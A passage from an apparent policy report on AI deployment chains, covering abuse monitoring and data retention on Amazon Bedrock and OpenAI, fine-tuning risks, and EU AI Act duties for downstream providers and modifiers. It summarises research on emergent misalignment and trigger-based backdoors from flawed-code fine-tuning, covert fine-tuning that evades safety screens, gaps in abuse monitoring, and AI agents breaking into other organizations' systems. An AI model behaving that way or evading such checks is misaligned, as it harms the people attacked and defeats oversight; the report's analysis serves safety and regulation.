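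The rules on Bedrock changed twice in 2026 as a result. In April, AWS still told customers, in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, that the service neither stored their prompts and answers nor shared them with developers. When Fable 5 arrived in June, AWS required customers to choose a setting that let AWS retain their data and share it with Anthropic. InfoQ quoted Amazon's warning that the data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary". Amazon has since stopped sharing any of this data with Anthropic. By November, AWS was keeping Fable's prompts and answers itself for up to 30 days, and its staff could review them. Bedrock normally rejects requests to Fable from customers who have set it to store nothing.

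This is a reasonable arrangement for customers who already trust Amazon with their data, but it is less good for detecting abuse. An attacker who used both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API would leave some of the evidence with each company. According to an April version of Amazon's abuse-detection page, AWS might share anonymized classifier statistics with developers. Anthropic could learn from these statistics that there was a problem on Bedrock, but not which customer to investigate.

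In October, Anthropic said that Bedrock didn't yet support the human review of automated flags that its trusted access program for cyber work normally requires. (It may have meant review by its own staff, since AWS says that Amazon staff can review Fable traffic.) For now, Bedrock customers can join the program only if they are exempt from data retention. As a result, the Bedrock customers with relaxed cyber safeguards are the ones with the fewest stored records. Anthropic has vetted them, which helps, but vetting doesn't protect against stolen credentials.

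OpenAI presented its own answer in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies, though they have since become more alike. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and approved customers can have their content left out. Under the new system, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls Private Safety Processing, the process has four steps:

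1. The customer stores its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. (In another version, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.)
2. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
3. If they find one, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can investigate, appeal and choose whether to share the content.

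Anthropic announced a similar compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, soon afterward. Both systems answer the objection that detection always requires the developer's staff to read private data, but they are only months old. In the meantime, Anthropic lets some customers use its Fable models for internal business applications with no data retention, and certain products built on Claude can extend this to their own business customers. AWS expects this arrangement to end on Bedrock on December 31, 2026. Until then, real-time filters still check those customers' requests, but there are no stored conversations to search for slow attacks.

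The new systems work best when the customer is the victim. A bank with a stolen password, for example, will want to investigate and knows what its staff normally do. The systems work less well when the customer has a reason to ignore misuse. A software company might not want to accuse a high-paying client, and the developer would have only a category and a severity score to persuade it with. Attacks spread over several customers are also harder to recognize if each customer's records are kept separately.

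Developers have kept some powers over customers who choose zero data retention. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm, and its staff can then review flagged content. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first, which would also warn a customer that was misusing the model. Whatever the retention setting, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Otherwise, customers who choose zero retention are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies, and a software company may have agreed to this without employing anyone who could do it.

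### How fine-tuning makes tests out of date

These safeguards suit the model the developer tested, but fine-tuning can change both what the model can do and which requests it refuses. A drug company that trains a model on its laboratory records might end up with one that is better at chemistry than any version the developer tested. As *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out, the developer can't predict every such change, and the firm that makes it may know too little about the underlying model to recognize the risk.

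Researchers had shown by 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. An expanded version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates as high as 50%.

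Models trained on secure code didn't develop the problem, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem, and the models that developed it seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive its user. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test.

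The 20% figure overstates the danger for a typical business. The researchers selected those eight questions, and on a broader set the rate was about 6%. Few companies would train a model on thousands of deliberately bad answers, but some might use old code full of unnoticed flaws. They would probably test the result on programming tasks, and a coding assistant could pass those tests even if its behavior had changed outside programming.

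The damage may be easy to repair once someone finds it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) saw the same effect with other kinds of bad training data and found that further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behavior. They also identified a pattern inside the model that could predict the problem. A developer that stores the fine-tuned weights could look for this pattern, but most deploying firms lack both access to the weights and the expertise.

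Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model on biology tasks with access to a web browser and on hacking challenges with programming tools. In both fields, the fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a proprietary OpenAI model that was itself below the High threshold. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

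This is a good way to test a model whose safeguards anyone can remove, because the developer measures roughly what a skilled attacker could achieve. But the reassuring result applies only to that model and the training methods of 2025. The original model was far enough behind the frontier that fine-tuning could improve it without pushing it past a threshold. GPT-6 Astra would have no such margin, because it reached the Critical cyber threshold without any help from customers.

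### Screening fine-tuning jobs

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's or host's service, the company running that service can check the training data, the finished model and the later traffic. OpenAI's documentation in 2025 described a test of each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice. If a model failed too many examples in one category, OpenAI blocked its deployment and told the customer which category it had failed. OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention for fine-tuning jobs, so customers can't avoid leaving a record.

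In April 2026, AWS described similar checks on Amazon Bedrock. It said it might run its classifiers on fine-tuned models as well as ordinary ones. A fine-tuning job could also fail if automated tests found answers that broke the original developer's terms, and the customer might still have to pay for it. AWS therefore enforces the developer's rules on a model that the developer may never see.

These tests should catch many accidents, such as a customer-service model that has stopped refusing violent requests, but deliberate attacks have evaded them. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues got a harmful dataset past the checks for GPT-4 by making each example look innocent. The resulting model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time and evaded safety tests and filters on requests and answers. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned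 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which then complied fully with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Moderation systems had improved and blocked some older techniques, but they didn't block this one.

Both studies involved experts who were trying to defeat the checks, so the results are a poor guide to how often ordinary customers cause harm. They do suggest that a passed test is weak evidence when the customer has bad intentions. Even a perfect version of OpenAI's test would not show whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, because it measures which requests the model refuses, not what the model can do. A fine-tuned chemistry model could refuse every harmful request in the test and still have become much better at chemistry.

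Keeping the best models out of fine-tuning services has been the more reliable protection. In late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, through Bedrock. OpenAI offered it for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini but not for GPT-5, then its leading model. Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time. OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning will reduce the risk further, but it will also inconvenience customers with harmless uses.

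None of these checks applies to downloaded weights. A firm that fine-tunes them on its own servers may be the only company able to know that the original tests are out of date. It may be legally required to test the new version, although in the EU this depends largely on how much compute it used for fine-tuning.

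## EU duties when a firm builds another firm's model into its product

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI models and another for the products that contain them, which it calls AI systems. A firm that builds another firm's model into its product is usually responsible for the system, while the model's developer stays responsible for the model. The system rules depend mainly on what the product is for, and the strictest model rules depend on how capable the model is.

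### Models, systems and three roles

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that firms can build into many products. The working test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model becomes a system once someone adds the other parts a user needs, such as a user interface.

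The definitions in the Act, which a law firm has marked up with this year's changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), create three main roles:

- The model provider develops a general-purpose model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name.
- The downstream provider builds a model into a system and offers that system.
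- The EU deployer uses the system professionally.

When a software company sells banks a coding assistant built on another firm's model, the developer of the underlying model is the model provider. The software company is a downstream provider because it sells the assistant under its own name but didn't train the model. A bank whose engineers use the assistant is an EU deployer. The software company would have the same role if it were based in Boston, because the Act applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market.

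Firms that host another firm's model are harder to classify under the Act. A developer that uploads its model to another firm's online repository remains the model provider, and offering a model through a cloud service is one way to place it on the market. The Act's importer and distributor roles cover firms that handle AI systems, not models. Amazon is the model provider for its own Nova models, but it seems to have no role under the Act's model rules when it sells access to Claude or GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock.

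Either Apple or Google could owe the EU's model duties for Apple's Siri models. The European Commission treats a company as a model's provider if it has another company develop the model on its behalf and then places it on the market. A company that builds its own model into its own product also counts as placing the model on the market. So if Google trained a model on Apple's behalf, Apple would probably owe the model duties in the EU as well as the system duties. If Google supplied Apple with one of its own models, Google would owe the model duties. It is unclear from the two companies' public statements which arrangement they have.

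### What the model provider owes

Article 53 of the Act applies to general-purpose models of any size. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the provider must:

- keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
- give separate documentation to firms that build the model into their systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
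- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The documentation for downstream providers covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the technical requirements for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The model's provider must offer it without waiting for a request. The documentation is meant to help downstream providers understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but the Commission's list of contents doesn't include test results, which belong in the documentation for the authorities. A software company could therefore receive everything on the list and still not learn how close the model came to a dangerous level of hacking ability, unless the model's provider had published this.

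Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by citing its safeguards. The Commission's view is that safeguards manage a risk the model still poses.

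Once a model is classed as having systemic risk, its provider must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. These risks include loss of human control, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Providers of models under free and open-source licenses are exempt from some of the Article 53 paperwork unless the model has systemic risk.

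The assessment has to cover risks from the model's use as well as its development, so the model's developer has to consider the products that other firms build with it. But the developer often has to do this without even a description of the finished product.

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the Code or by another adequate method, but following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. One of its commitments requires a provider to decide who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into four jobs (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and recommends how to fill them. All four jobs are inside the model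 provider, so assigning them doesn't settle whether, for example, Anthropic or Microsoft should test Copilot.

### What the downstream provider owes

A downstream provider whose product isn't high-risk has few duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has had to make sure that chatbot users are told they are dealing with AI and that generated content carries machine-detectable marks (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of products on sale before that date had until December 2 to add the marks. EU deployers have their own disclosure duties, for example when they publish deepfakes.

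Downstream providers and EU deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July. Firms previously had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but they no longer have to guarantee any particular level.

Nobody may sell a system for certain prohibited purposes, such as manipulating people harmfully or scoring them unfairly. The same regulation added a ban that resembles a true safety duty. Since December 2, a firm may not place on the market a system meant to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system not meant for this if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the firm lacks reasonable safeguards against them. The firm must correct misuse that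 it observes or that others report.

This ban applies to the provider of the system, even if another company trained the model. The European Union's examples of suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and detection of abuse. A company that builds a photo editor on another firm's image model can install filters and watch for abuse, but it can't clean the training data and probably can't do the refusal training. It therefore has to choose a model whose developer has done both well, or make up for the model's weaknesses with its own filters.

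### When a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system

The heavier system duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications. Others are parts of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document and secure the system, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The provider must also monitor the system after selling it.

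Article 25 can move these duties to a firm that didn't build the system. A distributor, importer, deployer or other company becomes the provider in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. As Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* sets out, a modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its assessed purpose.
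- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A firm can easily trigger the last case with a general assistant. Suppose a bank buys an assistant for drafting letters and its personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants. The bank has given the assistant a high-risk purpose without altering the software, and may have become the provider of a high-risk system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that firms need to anticipate such changes. When CERRE published it in June, the Commission was still writing its guidelines on how Article 25 works.

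However, the company that sold the assistant might already be responsible. A system's intended purpose includes what its provider writes in instructions and sales material. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that under the Commission's draft of May 2026, this could be a problem for general-purpose systems whose providers haven't clearly excluded high-risk uses. If the final version keeps this approach, a letter-drafting assistant whose seller hasn't clearly excluded those uses may be high-risk from the start.

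Sellers therefore have a strong reason to write an exclusion into their terms. They gained another in July. When a bank takes over as provider, the original seller must normally cooperate by supplying technical documentation, describing known failures and giving the bank access for testing. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. But the duty disappears if the seller clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms may thus protect the seller from the high-risk rules and also leave the bank without the information it needs to comply with them. (The developer is a separate supplier, and Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between it and whoever provides the high-risk system.)

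None of this applies yet, because the EU has postponed the main high-risk duties, including Article 25, until December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A hiring product launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for some time. Its provider will probably want to switch to a newer model within a year or so, and the regulation doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant design change. It would be odd if it didn't, since the new model could behave quite differently.

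### Models first supplied outside the EU

Many developers and their customers are outside the EU, so a model may reach Europe only inside another firm's product. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer supplies a model to a firm outside the EU and that firm sells a product containing it in the EU, the model counts as placed on the EU market when the product is. The developer is then the model provider, even if it never sold anything to a European customer.

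The one exception is when the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", which makes the firm that built the product the model provider instead. The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model in the EU, including its use in products intended for the EU.

For example, an American developer could train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and supply it only to customers in Asia. One customer, a travel company in Singapore, could then build the model into a holiday-planning assistant and later launch the assistant in Spain.

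If the contract doesn't mention Europe, the launch makes the American developer the model provider, with the duties in Articles 53 and 55, even if it doesn't know about the launch. The travel company is the downstream provider and must tell Spanish users that they are dealing with AI.

Suppose the contract prohibits any use of the model in the EU, alone or inside another product, and the travel company launches in Spain anyway. It has probably broken its contract, and it has become the provider of a model with systemic risk because the model's training compute was four times the threshold. It must notify the Commission, publish a summary of training data it has never seen and test the model for dangerous capabilities. If it uses the model through an API, it must also secure weights it doesn't hold.

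The travel company could hardly do any of this without the developer's help. A firm that becomes a model provider by fine-tuning needs to document only its own changes, but the guidelines offer no similar relief here. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million. The sensible choices are to leave Spain, switch models or persuade the developer to lift the exclusion.

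This rule has a reasonable purpose, which is to ensure that every general-purpose model in use in the EU has a provider without punishing a developer for a launch it had forbidden. But it can move the duties from a company that can perform them to one that can't. The guidelines also don't require the developer to enforce the exclusion, for example by blocking traffic from Europe, so a developer could in theory write the clause, ignore the breaches and keep collecting fees.

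The exclusion is probably of little use to the largest developers, because they have already placed their main models on the EU market by selling them there. It is more relevant to a model that a developer has held back from Europe. The guidelines also aren't binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Who supervises each company

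The AI Office supervises all model providers. Supervision of systems is divided between the AI Office and national authorities, and the Digital Omnibus changed the division in July 2026 by amending Article 75. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. It also has exclusive authority over AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever trained the model. National authorities supervise most other systems.

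| Product | Model provider | System provider | Who supervises the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI | AI Office |
| Coding assistant for banks | OpenAI | Software company | National authority |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot using Claude | Anthropic | Microsoft | National authority |
| Shopping assistant inside Amazon's store | Another developer | Amazon | AI Office, because the store is a very large platform |
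| Medical device with a developer's own model inside | Developer | Developer | National authority |

The table includes the medical device because the same-company rule has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. These exceptions don't apply to AI inside the very large platforms.

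The AI Office's authority over AI systems covers an EU deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If a bank uses ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the bank.

Article 75 could produce strange results for products that offer a choice of models. The AI Office would seem to be in charge of Copilot when it runs a model that Microsoft trained, but a national authority would seem to be in charge when the user switches to Claude. The article has no rule for a product that runs both kinds of model.

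A national authority investigating the coding assistant may also need information about the model. It can ask the AI Office to request this from the developer, which seems workable but slow. Some countries weren't ready for their own role. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing showing that only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. A company that builds on another firm's model may therefore face a less prepared regulator than one that builds on its own.

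### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers' duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission couldn't enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A recall would disrupt every product built on the model, even those whose makers had followed all the rules.

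The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the office asked companies whose models had systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to September 1.

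The AI Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and "monitoring how models are used" (Euronews, cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic might need Amazon's help to answer fully about monitoring, because Claude also runs on Amazon's servers, and Amazon holds the records of what Bedrock customers do with it.

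The AI Office also depends heavily on what providers choose to disclose. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), points out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about training compute and test results.

Downstream providers could supply some of this evidence, because they work with the models every day. Under Article 89(2), they can complain to the European Commission if they believe a model provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, for instance by withholding documentation. Since the Commission opened its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they can do so by emailing a signed form that explains why they qualify as downstream providers and what the model provider has done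 wrong, preferably with evidence.

Few companies may want to use the complaints channel. Complaints can't be anonymous, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the model provider can access the file when defending itself. A small software company would be accusing a supplier that it can't easily replace. Its employees may be able to report the problem anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. The channel also covers only model providers, so a company that gets its model through Bedrock can use it against the developer but not against Amazon.

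### A very capable model in an ordinary product

Under the Act, a more capable model can add to its developer's duties without adding to those of the firm that builds it into a product. Suppose the software company replaces the modest model in its coding assistant with GPT-6 Astra, which reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI has extensive duties because Astra is so capable. The software company's duties don't change, because its product is still a coding assistant, which normally isn't high-risk. A much simpler program that sorts job applications is high-risk because of what it is used for.

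The company must still disclose that the assistant is AI, mark its output as AI-generated, help its staff understand AI and avoid the practices the Act prohibits. The Act doesn't require it to test the finished assistant for dangerous capabilities, check who its users are or keep records that would help it detect an attack. It could remove its own filter, or write instructions that make the model less cautious, without breaking the Act's rules for ordinary systems. Doing so might break OpenAI's usage policy, and EU product safety and data protection laws still apply, but neither the policy nor those laws can substitute for a duty to test the product.

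There is a good case for putting most of the burden on the model's developer. Thousands of companies build on the same few models, and many couldn't competently repeat the developer's biology and hacking tests. Requiring every small firm with a chatbot to prove that the chatbot couldn't help build a weapon would mostly produce paperwork.

This argument is much weaker for testing the finished product and checking who uses it, which only the downstream provider can do. For most firms, lighter duties would be enough, such as keeping the developer's recommended safeguards in place and passing on reports of misuse. The new ban on intimate images already requires firms to maintain safeguards in systems that aren't high-risk, including systems built on another company's model. The Act has no equivalent for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

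## EU duties when a firm fine-tunes another firm's model

When a firm builds another firm's model into a product without changing it, the EU's model duties stay with the developer. But a firm that trains the model further can become the model provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's current approach, this depends mainly on how much compute the extra training took, and very few firms that fine-tune models use enough to qualify.

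The AI Act barely covers fine-tuning another firm's model. Article 25 moves duties to a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system, but it doesn't mention models. Two recitals, which explain the Act but aren't binding, address fine-tuning more directly. Recital 97 covers the possibility that firms may fine-tune models into new ones, and Recital 109 would limit a provider's duties to the modification. Neither makes clear which firm is the provider. The law firm Orrick's guide, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), notes that it could be the original provider, the modifier or both.

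In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give a good reason for treating a firm that modifies a model as a model provider. If a firm fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech from the forum 4chan, the original developer may never learn of it, and the resulting chatbot isn't a high-risk system. Nobody then has to assess the new version unless the firm counts as a model provider.

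### The one-third test

The European Commission filled this gap in its guidelines on general-purpose models, which address downstream modifiers, firms that change another firm's model without acting on that firm's behalf. A modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This principle is in paragraph 59 of the final text, C(2025) 7719 of November 19, 2025. It was paragraph 62 in the July version, so older commentaries may cite different numbers.

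Few firms could easily measure a change in generality or systemic risk, so the Commission offers an indicative test. Under this test, a firm that modifies a model counts as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute, for example because the developer hasn't disclosed it, and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it doesn't.

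Suppose a drug company trains another firm's model further on chemistry papers and laboratory records. The original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold is a third of that, 10^25 FLOP. If the company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it has no duties as a model provider. If it uses 1.2 × 10^25, it becomes a provider. But if it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and either amount of compute would make it a provider.

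| Original training compute (FLOP) | Does the modifier know it? | Line | Compute used for the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | Yes | 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 (17%) | Not a provider |
| 3 × 10^25 | Yes | 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 (40%) | Provider |
| 3 × 10^25 | No | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | Provider |
| 6 × 10^24 | Yes | 2 × 10^24 | 10^23 (1.7%) | Not a provider |
| 6 × 10^24 | No | 3.3 × 10^22 | 10^23 | Provider |

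The developer can therefore decide whether its customer has any duties by publishing the model's training compute or keeping it secret. A model provider doesn't have to disclose this figure to firms that build on its model, so a customer planning a large training run should ask for it. The last two rows show that secrecy matters even more for a model without systemic risk, where it can lower the threshold by a factor of up to 100.

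In practice, the fixed threshold will matter mostly when a developer licenses its weights privately. Anyone with a model's weights can count its parameters, and developers of open models often publish the amount of training data. Those two numbers are enough to estimate the training compute. The most secretive developers usually don't give customers the weights.

### How much training it takes to cross the line

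The one-third test is roughly a test of how much data the modifier used. Training compute depends on the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The original and modified models normally have the same number of parameters, so dividing the compute for the change by the compute for the original leaves the number of new tokens divided by the number of original tokens. Ordinary customization therefore falls as far short of this threshold as it does of Microsoft's, which uses the same fraction.

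The European Commission wanted a compute threshold that accounted for the model's size. A fixed number of operations would have been unfair to firms that modify large models, because training on the same data takes more compute when a model has more parameters. The Commission also concedes that few current modifications reach the threshold and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

Reinforcement learning could bring more firms over the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times and learns from the score each attempt gets, which can take far more compute than training it to copy examples. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that all the training of OpenAI's o1 model after the initial run may have taken 40% of its total compute. On that estimate, the later training used about two thirds as much compute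 as the initial run. The test didn't apply to OpenAI because it was training its own model, but another firm doing the same would have used about twice the compute needed to become a provider.

Company announcements may give a firm's share of the finished model's total compute. A firm crosses the one-third threshold when that share exceeds a quarter, because a quarter of the total is a third of the remaining three quarters.

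The test can also miss a modifier whose finished model is just above the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk if one company had done all the training. But the modifier added only 31% as much compute as the original training used, so under the indicative test it isn't a provider. The Commission's consultation draft of April 2025 would have covered this modifier by adding the two amounts together. Hacker and Holweg approved of this draft rule because it stopped firms from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing the training among themselves. The published section on modifiers has no such rule.

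The compute thresholds may change. As of May 2026, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed no revisions. But the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that put a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one.

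Raising the systemic-risk threshold would turn more modifiers into providers, though with lighter duties. If it went up to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would normally no longer count as having systemic risk. The fixed line for modifiers that couldn't find out or estimate that model's original compute would then fall from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission could avoid this by changing the fixed line at the same time.

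### What the new provider owes

A modifier that crosses the threshold has fewer duties than a firm that trained a model from scratch. Its technical documentation needs to cover only the change, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. The drug company, for example, would have to describe its chemistry papers but not the developer's original data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

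A firm that modifies another firm's model has much heavier duties if the original model has systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, so the firm must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, including safety tests.

It is less clear whether these heavier duties are also limited to the change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines, says that all of a modifier's duties are, which fits the general wording of Recital 109. But the Commission explains the limit only for the documents and the copyright policy. The limit would make little sense for a safety test. Whether the drug company's model can help someone make a chemical weapon depends on both what the developer taught it and what the company added, so the company has to test the whole model.

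A firm that fine-tunes another firm's model could save a lot of work by starting from the developer's test results, but the developer doesn't have to share them. A large drug company might get them by negotiating, or pay specialists to repeat the tests. A smaller firm would have more trouble doing either, though a firm that can afford 10^25 FLOP of training is unlikely to be small.

The developer remains the provider of the original model, and the rules treat its own further training differently from another firm's. Orrick points out that anything the original provider does to its model after the main training run is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. If the developer did the drug company's chemistry training itself, it would be updating a model for which it already has duties, and those duties would continue. This gives the drug company a reason to pay the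 developer for the training instead of licensing the weights, at least if the developer then offers the result as its own model.

### Fine-tuning through an API

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, it isn't obvious which of them modified the model, because the customer chooses the data and orders the training, but the developer runs it and stores the resulting weights.

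The European Commission addresses which firm counts as having modified the model only in a footnote. It calls for a case-by-case assessment, says that who controls the weights may be an important factor, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. This suggests that the developer will often count as the firm that made the change. The tuned version would then be part of the developer's model, and the one-third test wouldn't apply.

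The footnote matters most for small changes. If a customer fine-tunes a copy of the weights on its own servers and stays below the compute threshold, no firm becomes the provider of the tuned version. If the customer makes the same change through the developer's service and the developer counts as the modifier, the developer's duties for the model extend to the tuned version, however little compute the fine-tuning used. For a model with systemic risk, these duties include assessing and reducing the risks.

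Control of the weights is a sensible factor, since whoever stores a tuned model can test and delete it. But developers may be reluctant to accept responsibility for thousands of versions trained on data they didn't choose, and could respond by offering fewer models for fine-tuning or blocking more training jobs.

Cloud hosts make the question harder. When a customer fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, Amazon seems to control the weights, although it neither trained the original model nor chose the new data. The footnote doesn't address three-firm arrangements. If control of the weights decided the matter, Amazon could be a downstream modifier, but most fine-tuning jobs would be far too small to make it a provider.

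Apple refined four of its Siri models using Gemini's outputs. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it doesn't require the other model's weights. Hacker and Holweg would generally treat a distilled model as a new model, which would make the firm that distilled it the provider, however little compute it used. On that view, Apple would be the provider of the four Siri models if it did the distilling itself and they are general-purpose. But the guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't discuss distillation, so Apple could argue that it had only modified an existing model.

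### Small changes that make a model dangerous

The main objection to the one-third test is that a firm can weaken a model's safeguards with very little compute. The experiment that made GPT-4o misbehave by fine-tuning it on flawed code used 6,000 examples. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but if it had 100 billion parameters and each example had 500 tokens, one pass through the data would take 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the fixed threshold for models with systemic risk.

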